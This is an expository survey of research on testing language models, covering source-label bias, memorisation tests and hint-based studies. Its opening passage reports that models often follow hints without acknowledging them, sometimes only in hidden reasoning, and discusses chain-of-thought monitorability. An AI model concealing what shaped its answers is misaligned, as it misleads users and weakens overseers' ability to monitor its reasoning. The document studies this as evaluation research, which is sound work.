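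Young ran each question once with each hint, so sampling noise may explain some of the changed answers. *CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter design. It includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and makes them open-ended so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

A model may acknowledge a hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer, which is often all the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed, from 12 models with public weights. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, and in neither its reasoning nor its answer in 11.8%. Someone reading only the answers would therefore have learned of the hint's influence in about a third of cases.

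Newer models also use hints without saying so. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven, including GPT-5.5. All of them followed simple hints, often without acknowledging it. The study's measure of this concealment was higher than on questions without hints, by amounts ranging from 0.03 for two open models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. When the models first had to decode the hint, most of them chose the hinted answer about as often as they did without one, and for GPT-5.5 the increase was only 0.05. Three open models showed little or no difference between simple and harder hints. The models may have been unable to decode the harder hints, or less willing to use them once they had to write out the steps, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

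### Swapping a premise inside the reasoning

A tester can also check whether each reasoning step depends on the premises it should rest on. Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, did this with 50 artificial logic puzzles with known correct proofs. A simple puzzle might give the premises "Alex is a wumpus" and "Every wumpus is a tumpus", from which it follows that Alex is a tumpus. To test the second premise, Nakamura replaces "tumpus" with an invented word throughout the puzzle and runs the model again. If the conclusion now contains the new word, that step depended on the premise.

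With GPT-4o, the test found 82% of the dependencies in the proofs, and 79% of the dependencies it reported were real, giving a combined F1 score of 0.806. Asking the model the same question five times and checking whether the steps agreed scored 0.343, because agreement between runs does not show which premise a step used. Of the test's 39 false alarms, 36 came from random variation between outputs, so repeating each run should remove many of them.

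GPT-4o solved all 50 puzzles, but in 33 of them (66%) at least one step stayed the same when a premise that the proof requires was changed. Nakamura calls this "right answer, wrong reasoning", but all 33 cases involve premises like "Alex is a wumpus", and the test cannot detect whether the model used them. Replacing "wumpus" throughout the puzzle also changes the rule that every wumpus is a tumpus, so the conclusion is still that Alex is a tumpus. The 66% is therefore not evidence of faulty reasoning. Nakamura also found 30 cases in which a step explicitly cited a premise but stayed the same when the premise changed, and this limitation of the test may account for many of them.

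To get around the problem, Nakamura also replaced the word in one premise only. If Alex becomes a "glumpus" while the rule still concerns wumpuses, the conclusion no longer follows. But every later step then changes too, even those that don't use the premise directly. Nakamura filtered out most of these indirect changes by ignoring a change when the step just before it had also changed. Combining the two kinds of replacement raised the share of dependencies found from 82% to 90%, but lowered the share of reported dependencies that were real from 79% to 76%.

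## Is the same text judged differently when its stated author changes?

A tester who alters a fact in a document may end up measuring how the model reacts to errors. Changing only the source label avoids this problem because the text stays the same. The letter from Marta's previous employer is equally accurate and well written under a famous university's letterhead or an obscure one's, so if the model's answers differ by more than sampling noise, the label caused the difference.

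The result can still be hard to interpret. The label may be a legitimate reason to judge the text differently if, for example, a famous university checks its reference letters more carefully. The label may also clash with the text, as when a letter about "our small college" appears on Harvard's letterhead. Changing the label then also introduces a contradiction, so the test no longer changes only the stated author.

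### Statements by "a person from China"

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large each write 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccination mandates and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements, from 0 to 1, under ten conditions. In one condition, the prompt named no author. In the other nine, it attributed the statement to "a person", a person from France, China or the US, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models. This produced 192,000 ratings.

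Without a label, the models' ratings of one another's statements averaged more than 90% agreement. The label "a person from China" lowered agreement the most. R1's average fell by 6.2 points across all topics and by 24.4 points on politics and international relations. On those political topics, Grok 2's average fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not significant. The label "a person" had only a small effect, so having a stated author doesn't by itself explain these drops. Attributing statements to an unnamed language model changed average agreement by less than one point.

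R1's agreement with a statement in favour of recognising Taiwan as an independent state was 0.85 when the stated author was "a person" and 0 when it was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 0.95 to 0 when the author was "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the statement didn't fit the American system. These are single ratings, so sampling noise may have exaggerated the contrasts, but the explanations suggest that the models sometimes judged whether a statement suited its author instead of whether it was right.

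Germani and Spitale argue that this pattern arises because the models expect people to share their government's views, and they doubt that explicit xenophobia is the cause. In support, the Chinese label had no visible effect on environmental topics, and it raised R1's agreement by 1.2 points on the war in Gaza. However, it also lowered agreement on public health, where the statements conflict less obviously with the Chinese government's views. A further test could include statements that match that government's position. If the models penalise a mismatch, the label should not lower their agreement with these statements, whereas a general distrust of Chinese authors would lower it whether or not the statements match.

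### Universities in peer review

Human reviewers also respond to an author's reputation. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Huber and colleagues sent 3,300 potential reviewers a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 65.4% of those who saw only the junior researcher's name.

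Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran a similar test on four language models, collecting 8,910 evaluations of economics papers. Three of the four rated a paper higher when it carried the name of a leading male economist than when it was anonymous.

Comparing an anonymous paper with one by a famous author, though, mixes the effect of prestige with the effect of naming any author. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, measured both effects. They had GPT-4o mini act as editor and reviewer for ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, under 40 invented authors at four universities: Harvard, Stanford, and a less prestigious public university in the same state as each. Naming an author lowered the share of reviews recommending rejection by 1.7 percentage points. That share was about 6.7% across all the reviews, almost all of which named an author. Moving the author to a less prestigious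 university raised the share by 0.5 percentage points, which was barely significant (p = 0.045). The effect on quality scores was more robust but also small. A less prestigious university lowered the editor's score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%.

The model may also recognise the text. Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini could name who had written six of the ten papers. *PNAS* had published them after the model's training data ended, but earlier versions and press coverage were already in circulation. The researchers changed the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the authors. Otherwise, it might have judged a paper by its real author regardless of the stated one.

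*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) compared eight highly ranked universities with eight lower-ranked ones, using 252 submissions to a machine-learning conference. All nine models favoured the highly ranked group, but most comparisons ended in a tie. For papers that the conference had accepted, Ministral 8B gave the higher score to the highly ranked university in 4.3% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 1.5%. When the researchers instead calculated an average score from the model's probabilities, the figures were 68.6% and 26.6%, which they describe as a hidden bias. But a difference of 0.01 points counts as a win the same as a difference of a whole point, so these percentages show which group the model favours without measuring by how much.

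Some reviews mentioned the affiliation openly. One included the comment "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign", referring to Carnegie Mellon University. Another listed the University of Lagos as a minor concern because of "potential resource constraints".

### How much should a label count?

Howell and colleagues argue that reacting to a university's prestige is bias because the papers are identical, so the prestige adds no information about the work. That is true for the researchers, who can compare the versions. The model sees only one version and cannot check everything in it, such as whether the authors ran the experiment as described. If one university's results hold up more often than another's, the university's name is evidence about the things the model cannot check.

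For a claim that is either true or false, Bayes' rule gives the weight that a source deserves:

odds(true | source, text) = odds(true | source) × strength of the text

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The strength of the text is how many times more likely such a text would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose source A is right 90% of the time and source B 60% of the time, so the odds are 9 for A and 1.5 for B. If the text provides no evidence either way, its strength is 1, and a reasonable reader would give A's claim a 90% probability and B's 60%. If the text contains a blunder that makes such a text 99 times more likely if the claim is false, the probabilities fall to about 8% and 1.5%.

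So replacing A with B should lower the reader's confidence by 30 points in the first case and by about seven in the second. A 30-point drop in the second case would show that the reader gave the source too much weight. If A and B were equally reliable, any drop would be a mistake. The rule also assumes that the text is equally strong evidence whoever wrote it, which may not be true when the stated author doesn't fit the content.

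A model may also be wrong about how sources differ. Howell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano write 8,000 CVs for their invented academics. The model gave tenure (a permanent post) more often to those at prestigious universities, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive ones. This is only indirect evidence about the reviews, which came from a different model.

Judgments can also be held to standards other than accuracy. A journal may want reviewers to apply the same criteria to every paper, and can forbid them to consider the author's university even if it predicts quality. For the statements about Taiwan, the author's nationality is not evidence for or against independence.

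### Passages with a known answer

Errors are easier to identify when the tester knows the right response. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) gave three models 500 search questions, each with several passages, only one of which contained the answer. The models had to answer each question and cite the relevant passage. The researchers labelled every passage as written by either a human or a language model.

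In one comparison, people had written all the passages. When the passage with the answer was labelled "human" and the others "LLM", Llama 3 8B cited the right passage for 388 questions. When the researchers reversed the labels, it did so for 348. The labels gave no information about which passage contained the answer, so they should not have affected which one the model cited. GPT-4's count fell less, from 370 to 353. The number of questions Llama answered correctly also fell less than its correct citations, from 404 to 392.

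The "human" label had the same effect when a model had rewritten all the passages. Earlier studies found that language models prefer text written by language models. These two effects are opposite, so a test that changed the text and the label together could have missed both.

### News outlets, journals and shops

Labels matter more when a model chooses what a user will see. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) gave twelve models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to choose one. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names, and the models chose right-leaning articles more often under left-leaning or centrist labels. Without this swap, an auditor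 could easily mistake a preference for certain outlets for a preference for certain opinions. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference.

Some of the preferences were sensible. In a separate experiment with identical content, the models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was medicine, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Other preferences were inconsistent. Models often reacted differently to an outlet depending on whether its age was given in years or as the year it was "established in", though both give the same information. At least one of those reactions must be unreasonable.

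The label also has to be one that the model recognises. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that used its name, but in only 53% of those that used its X handle, @apfactcheck. A tester who used only the handle might have concluded that the model had no preference.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented both sources and facts so that real outlets' reputations and facts learned in training wouldn't affect the results. They gave 13 models two equally plausible versions of a fact, such as a person's date of birth, and measured how much adding source labels changed the probability of each answer. The models generally favored information from government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. This ranking may well be reasonable when there is nothing else to go on, but the experiment can't show whether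 it leads to more accurate answers, because neither version is true. Repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse the preference, which is harder to defend because repetition alone adds no evidence.

The preferences can also lead to worse choices. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had twelve models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They identified the websites each model preferred or avoided, then compared pairs of items in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When a model selected only one item from a pair, it typically chose the worse one 68% of the time if that item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site. When the sites were reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time.

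Those items also differed in other ways, so the researchers took pairs that met the same requirements and swapped the sites' names, showing each pair in both orders. Every model chose an item more often under the preferred name. For products, the difference ranged from 19 percentage points for GPT-5.4 nano to 65 for Llama 4 Maverick.

Song and colleagues also showed that such a preference can arise when a source's name is a useful clue to quality during training. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products labelled with the names of invented shops. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good.

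Sometimes a model uses the shop to guess at missing information. The researchers noticed that when a user had set a price limit and the product descriptions gave no price, models justified their choice by saying that the preferred shop was usually cheap. To test this, they added the same acceptable price to both products or changed the instructions. The table shows how often five models chose the preferred shop's product:

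| Model | No price given | Same price for both | Told that the shop has no bearing on price | Told that the other shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 69% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 66% | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96% | 94% | 98% | 74% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 88% | 59% | 88% | 76% |

Guesses about price seem to explain most of Tulu's preference but explain very little of Qwen's, which may reflect guesses about something else the descriptions left out, such as quality or delivery. Telling the models that the shop had no bearing on price hardly changed their choices. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap had a larger effect, but this replaces one assumption about a shop with another and gives no information about the products.

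## Can changing names or details show that a model has memorised a text?

A novelist who suspects that a company trained its model on her book can't retrain the model without it. But she can show the model a passage from the book and an altered version of the same passage. If the model has memorised the book, it should do better on the original, provided that the altered version would be equally hard for someone who had read neither. (Memorisation means the ability to reproduce or recognise particular training text beyond what general knowledge of the language would allow.)

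The two versions are often not equally hard. An edit can make a passage clumsy, a sum more difficult or a report less informative, and any of these can lower a model's score without memorisation playing a part:

score on original − score on variant = effect of memorisation + effect of the edit

A tester can estimate how much of a drop in score comes from the edit itself, rather than from memorisation, by making the same kind of edit to texts written after the model's training ended. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of well-known problems but only 80% of the altered versions. On new problems, the same kind of edit lowers its score from 85% to 78%. The edit itself then seems to account for seven of the ten points lost on the well-known problems, which leaves three for memorisation. This assumes that the edit itself lowers scores equally on old and new texts.

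### Missing names in novels

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, tested what OpenAI's models knew of 571 works of fiction. From each book they took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one person's name and no other names. They blanked out the name and asked the model to supply it. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo" for a passage from *Things Fall Apart* in which a man and his family take baskets of seed yams to the farm and start planting.

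The text around the blank gives almost no clue to the missing name. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would be right 0.6% of the time, and one of the researchers, working from the passages alone, got none right. GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first Harry Potter book. It averaged 2% on English-language novels from outside the United States and Britain.

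The test also passed a rare check against known training data. The early model BERT scored close to zero on almost every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Chang and colleagues found the novel in BookCorpus, one of BERT's training sets.

A high score still doesn't show that the developer had a copy of the book. GPT-4 did best on books whose sentences appear most often on the web. For books in copyright, many of those sentences were on sites such as Goodreads, Quizlet and LitCharts, which carry quotations, reviews and study notes. A model could learn much of Harry Potter from such pages. A model may also be able to answer just by recognising the book and naming its main character, which helps with *Alice* because the missing name is very often Alice.

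*OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) used passages with a more even spread of characters. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, supplied the missing name in 38.6% of passages from 20 English novels, while models scored close to zero on books published in 2024. The researchers then machine-translated the passages into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they could find no published translation of any of the books. GPT-4o still supplied the name 6.3% of the time. When the translated passages included the names, it identified the author and title 69.4% of the time. It can't have memorised translations that didn't exist, so it must have recognised the characters or events. A correct answer can therefore reflect knowledge of a story even if the model hasn't memorised the sentences.

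Other names in a passage give the model clues to the hidden one. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) tried the test on scientific papers and found that models did consistently better with one name hidden than with all of them hidden. A test that leaves other names visible may partly measure how well the model guesses from them.

### The original among paraphrases

In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used a multiple-choice quiz. They took about 34 passages from each of 165 books and had Claude 2.0 write three paraphrases of each passage. The model being tested had to pick the original from the four versions. Because models tend to favour certain positions in a list, the researchers asked each question in all 24 possible orders. A book's score is the share of correct answers across all its passages and orders.

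Guessing would pick the original passage 25% of the time. But a model might beat that by telling a human author's prose from a machine's paraphrase, without having seen either before, so Duarte and colleagues used books published in 2023 or later as a comparison. For older books, ChatGPT picked the original 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 did so 73% of the time. For five other models, the researchers could use token probabilities to correct for the models' preference for certain answer positions or to run rival methods. Averaged over these five models, a randomly chosen older book scored higher than a randomly chosen newer one about 92% of the time.

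Duarte and colleagues checked whether the quiz was easier for older books. Ten people averaged 34% on it and did better on the newer books, the opposite of the models' pattern. In a second check, ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases instead of Claude 2.0, and Claude 2.1's ability to separate older books from newer ones fell from 95% to 88% on the same measure. Claude 2.1 may therefore have been partly spotting paraphrases that resembled its own writing.

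Older and newer books also differ in ways that the quiz can't control for. Many of the older ones were bestsellers, and Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that quotations in blogs and forums may have raised these books' scores. A high score is good evidence that the model was trained on the passages, but they may have come from a fan site rather than the book itself.

These figures all come from models that their developers have since replaced. A newer model might have memorised more because it is larger, or might reveal less because its developer has trained it not to reproduce books, so the old scores don't reliably predict how current models would score.

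### School mathematics with new names and numbers

Developers often report a model's score on public test questions, but a high score may reflect memory if the questions and answers were in the training data. One well-known test set is GSM8K, which has about 8,500 school-level word problems. To test for memorisation, Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 of these problems into templates and filling each with 50 new combinations of names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

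Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models, all small ones with public weights, such as Llama 3 8B. The drop was statistically significant in only eight. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some models did do worse. But with only 100 original problems, a score of 80% has a margin of error of up to eight points in either direction, so a drop of a few points could easily be chance.

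The new problems were also harder, because they contained larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. Suppose a problem about five boxes of 40 pens becomes one about 12 boxes of 85 pens. Its total rises from 0.70 + 1.60 = 2.30 to 1.08 + 1.93 = 3.01. Larger numbers have more digits and appear less often in training data, so a model is more likely to get the arithmetic wrong even if it has never seen either problem. Adjusting for number size made the drop non-significant in half of the remaining cases.

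The drop also depended on how the prompt's eight worked examples were written. For five of the eight affected models, it was no longer significant when the examples were written in any of four other ways. Memorising the answers to the original problems would not easily explain why rewriting the examples helped with the new problems. These results leave little support for a general claim about reasoning.

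Some papers still repeat the original interpretation. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (November 2026) cites the drop as a sign that memorisation explains part of models' performance on GSM8K. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) cites it as evidence that changing names and numbers significantly reduces performance.

None of this reveals much about the strongest current models, which can do far more than school arithmetic. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, point to models' growing ability to solve open problems in mathematics, which they attribute to learning general patterns. A model can't recall the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. It may still have memorised GSM8K, and a new test could miss this because the GSM-Symbolic templates are public and developers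 may since have trained models on the variants. A model that had memorised both versions would do equally well on both. *LPDS* (2026) adds new names and objects to the templates, which makes an exact match with training data less likely, but it keeps the structure of each problem.

### Forecasts about disguised companies

Researchers in finance often test a model by giving it an old news story or company report and asking what happened next. If the event took place before the model's training ended, the model may recall the outcome instead of predicting it. To try to prevent this, researchers often replace the company's name with a placeholder such as "FIRM_1". If the forecasts get worse, recall might explain the difference, as long as the model can't identify the company and replacing the name hasn't removed useful information. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that both conditions can fail.

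In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) hid the names, places, dates and numbers in transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, then gave the transcripts to GPT-4o. One transcript mentioned production bottlenecks, a retail division and design centres. GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018.

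Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, compared two ways of disguising calls from a broad range of US companies. One used software to replace names and numbers with placeholders. The other used GPT-4o mini to hide them, check whether the company was still recognisable, and paraphrase the text if it was, for up to three rounds. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, gave models no text, only share prices and figures calculated from them, with the names and dates disguised.

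| Study | What the model saw | Model | Company identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | Disguised calls by Apple, Meta and Microsoft | GPT-4o | 100% |
| Wu and colleagues | Calls with placeholders | GPT-4o mini | 67% |
| Wu and colleagues | Calls disguised and paraphrased by a model | GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Disguised share prices of large Chinese companies | Ten frontier models | At most 3% |

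The tests in the first and third rows used essentially the same method of disguise. The larger model in the first probably explains part of the difference, but fame must matter too, because a model could learn how Apple's executives talk from many more texts. The last row covers models from ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so even strong recent models can fail to identify a company when given only prices, though they might still succeed with a transcript.

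Many researchers change fewer details. *CAME* (2026) replaces only the company's name and warns that this doesn't guarantee anonymity. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) tests hiding names and stock symbols while leaving the date in the prompt. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) exchanges names between texts instead of using placeholders. The resulting text looks more natural, but a model might draw on what it learned in training about the wrong company.

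The second condition fails when the hidden details help to interpret the text. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 job cuts. The cuts may signal collapse at a struggling retailer or discipline at a profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees."

To measure the loss, they used calls that took place after the model's training ended, so it couldn't have learned the outcomes. GPT-4o mini estimated the chance that each company's credit rating would be lowered within a year. When its estimate from the original transcript was one standard deviation higher, the company's actual risk was 6.1 percentage points higher. For the two disguised versions, the figures were 4.7 and 4.9 points. Disguising the transcripts therefore made the estimates less informative even though the model had no outcomes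 to recall. With older calls, a researcher could easily have mistaken the same decline for proof of recall.

Wu and colleagues also asked the model to cite the passage behind each judgment. About 40% of the loss arose because masking led the model to cite different evidence or none. The rest came from cases where it cited the same passage but judged it differently.

Hiding names can also improve a forecast. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, Glasserman and Lin found that forecasts from headlines with the company names hidden did better than those from the original headlines, even for dates within the training period. Their explanation is that general knowledge about a company can distract a model from the news.

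Zhu and colleagues saw a related effect in a simulated stock market. When one model could see a company's stock symbol, it recommended the share as a "defensive blue-chip", although its only other information was price data. When they hid the symbol, it declined to trade in all 25 trials. But in a larger experiment with the model Step-3.5-Flash, real names and dates brought no advantage. The median return was −2.1% with them and −1.8% with disguised ones. The model's behaviour depended on a company's reputation, and there was no sign that it recalled future prices.

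Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, do the reverse of masking. They remove the news and keep only the company's name and a date, then ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their measure of recall is

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

Kodak's shares rose as much as 318% on 29 July 2020, after news of a government loan. Given only the company's name and the date, Llama 3.3 70B assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Average lookahead propensity was well above zero for years covered by the training data and fell almost to zero immediately after them, which is strong evidence that it measures something learned in training.

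They then checked whether recall affected forecasts based on headlines. On average, a one-step improvement in the model's reading of a headline went with a 0.21% higher return the next day. When LAP was one standard deviation higher, that figure rose by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. The relationship was no longer significant for dates after training ended, but this result is weaker than it looks because LAP hardly varies when it is close to zero. The method still avoids the main problems of masking, since it doesn't require hiding the source from the model or keeping a masked text as informative as the original.

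### Memorised or merely predictable

A model can also reproduce a training text because the text is easy to predict. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of counting from 1 to 1,000. A model that can count will produce the sequence whether or not it was in the training data.

One study used artificial languages, in which the exact probability of every string was known. Strings with the same probability were about equally easy for the model to learn, so an unseen string could serve as an equally hard variant of a string in the training data. If the model did better on the training string, that was evidence of memorisation. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly for English, so the comparison has to be rougher.

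Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, proposed a measure for real text in February 2026. They split a training text into an opening p and a continuation s, and count s as memorised if

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition requires the model to be reasonably likely to produce the continuation after its own opening. For names, the threshold m is 1%. The second requires the continuation to be much more likely after that opening than after others. The estimate of P(s) is the average probability of the same continuation after 5,000 random openings from the training data.

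Suppose a model completes one passage with "United States of America" and another with the name of an obscure club, each with a probability of 20%. After random openings, the average probability is 1% for the country and 0.01% for the club, so the original openings make them 20 and 2,000 times more likely, respectively. With the threshold n set at 100, only the club counts as memorised. Tiwari and colleagues set n separately for each model, using continuations known to be easy to predict.

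They applied the measure to the largest models in two older families, LLaMA and OPT. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The share was highest for names, many of which belonged to well-known places and politicians. Even among passages that appeared only once in the training data, around 40% failed. Earlier studies that counted every reproduced passage as memorised may therefore have greatly overstated memorisation.

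Tiwari and colleagues checked the measure against the results of retraining a small model without each of 50 texts, a method covered in the next section. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. But the measure can also be high for a famous fact that the model didn't learn from any one text. A model is very likely to produce "Ouagadougou" after "The capital of Burkina Faso is" and very unlikely to produce it after a random opening, so the ratio is high. Yet the model could have learned the fact from any of thousands of pages, and removing one of them would make no difference. The measure also requires token probabilities and a sample of the training data, so most outsiders can't use it. Tiwari and colleagues haven't yet adapted it to models further trained as chatbots.

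### Strings planted at random

An author can avoid most of these problems by adding a random number to a paper before publishing it. Suppose Marta Olsen uses a computer to draw a random nine-digit number and adds the line "The reference number is 604918273" to her next paper. After a company releases a new model, she can compare the probability the model assigns to this line with those it assigns to the same line with other numbers.

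Carlini and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *The Secret Sharer* (2019), where they planted random strings in training data and measured how well models remembered them. They list all the strings that could have been planted, rank them from most to least probable according to the model, and calculate

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

|R| is the number of possible strings, here a billion, and rank is the position of the planted one. If Marta's number comes first, its exposure is 29.9. If it comes 1,000th, its exposure is about 19.9. Ranking a billion strings is slow, so a tester can estimate the rank from a random sample.

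If the model never saw the planted line, or any text influenced by it, every rank is equally likely, so the probability of an exposure of at least 10 is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. Because Marta drew the number at random, this holds even though some numbers, such as 123456789, are easier to predict than others. She therefore doesn't have to show that the variants are equally hard to predict.

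Unlike a random number, the text of a published book such as Lewis Carroll's *Alice* wasn't chosen at random from a list of equally likely alternatives, so there is no such list to rank it against. Paraphrases, newer novels and passages with other names can stand in for that list, but each differs from the original in ways that could affect the score. A model also can't guess a random number from the plot or learn it from a summary that leaves it out.

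The developer may still have got the number from a copy of the paper on another website, so a high exposure shows that the training data contained the number, but not where it came from. If Marta can't see token probabilities, she can shuffle her number in with 99 unused ones drawn in the same way and ask the model to pick one. A model that had never seen the number would pick it 1% of the time.

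Little could be concluded if the model failed to pick the number. The developer may have filtered out the line, or the model may have been trained on the paper without memorising a number that appeared only once. Repeating the number throughout the paper would make the model more likely to memorise it, but would also help a developer find and remove it.

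## Would the output differ if a document had been left out of training?

The most direct way to test whether a document changed what a model writes is to train one model with the document and another without it, then compare their outputs. A planted number can show only that the document was in the training data. Outsiders can't run this comparison on a commercial model, so most of the evidence comes from smaller models that researchers trained themselves.

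### Counterfactual memorisation

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman defined memorisation by comparing programs trained with and without a given example, where the programs sort examples into categories. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat photograph mislabelled "chair". A program trained on the photograph may learn to answer "chair" for it, but a program trained on everything else would not, so the answer depends on that one example.

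Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the definition to text. The counterfactual memorisation of a document x is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

S is a random selection from the training data, A is the training procedure, and A(S) is the model it produces. M is the model's score on x, here the share of tokens it predicts correctly given the real preceding text. E is an average over many selections and over the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The first term covers models trained with x, and the second covers models trained without it.

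Suppose a university trains six small models on random selections from its archive, which contains a paper by Marta Olsen. The three models trained on the paper correctly predict 78%, 80% and 82% of its tokens, and the other three predict 37%, 41% and 42%. The paper's counterfactual memorisation is the difference between the two averages, 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. Models trained without the paper still predict about 40% of its tokens from grammar, stock phrases and general chemistry. The university can measure that share directly, while tests on a finished model can only estimate it from paraphrases or newer books.

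Zhang and colleagues applied the method to three collections of about two million documents each. An old press announcement printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and a news report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. An article about stock options scored only 0.04, because the collection contained many others that differed in little more than the company's name and the prices. Other texts scored low because they were so badly formatted that even the models trained on them couldn't predict them. A low score can therefore mean that a text is predictable, that it has near-duplicates, or that the model failed to learn it.

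The score also depends on when training stops. A model trained without a text gets better at predicting it while learning the language, then gets worse as it starts to memorise other texts. Ghosh and colleagues therefore propose a stricter measure, contextual memorisation, which uses the best result that a model trained without the text reaches at any stage. Suppose this model's loss on the text (a measure of prediction error) falls to 2.0 and then rises to 2.6, while a model trained with the text ends at 1.5. Ghosh and colleagues' version of counterfactual memorisation compares 1.5 with 2.6, a reduction of 42%. Contextual memorisation compares 1.5 with 2.0, a reduction of 25%. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 passes through the data, although accuracy on new text began to fall after about five, so this effect probably accounts for part of their scores.

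Researchers can define the same quantity for images. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare the log-probability that an image generator produces a particular training image with the log-probability when that image was left out of training.

### Fewer training runs

Testing documents one at a time is rarely practical because each document needs its own set of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculated in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that testing n examples this way takes about n/σ² runs, where σ is the acceptable standard error. For 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1, that is five million runs.

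Feldman and Zhang avoided retraining separately for each example by training every model on a random 70% of the data. Each model then provides evidence about every example, because it was trained either with or without it. The number of runs needed for an estimate with standard deviation σ falls to roughly 1/σ², however many examples there are. They still trained 2,000 to 4,000 models per image collection. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 language models per text collection, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had any given document and 300 did not. Retraining only the network's last layer takes less computation, but it failed completely to detect memorised examples in Feldman and Zhang's tests.

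Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, reduced the number of models to two. They split a collection into random halves and trained one model on each. For a text in the first half, the Target Reference Advantage is the average, over its tokens, of

log p(token | first model) − log p(token | second model)

If the first model gives a patient's identifier a probability of 0.60 per token and the second gives it 0.03, the advantage is ln 20, or about 3.0. Both models can learn patterns that occur in both halves, so these cancel out. But the two models share no documents from the collection, so the method can't attribute the advantage to one document with certainty. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual memorisation is the more direct measure.

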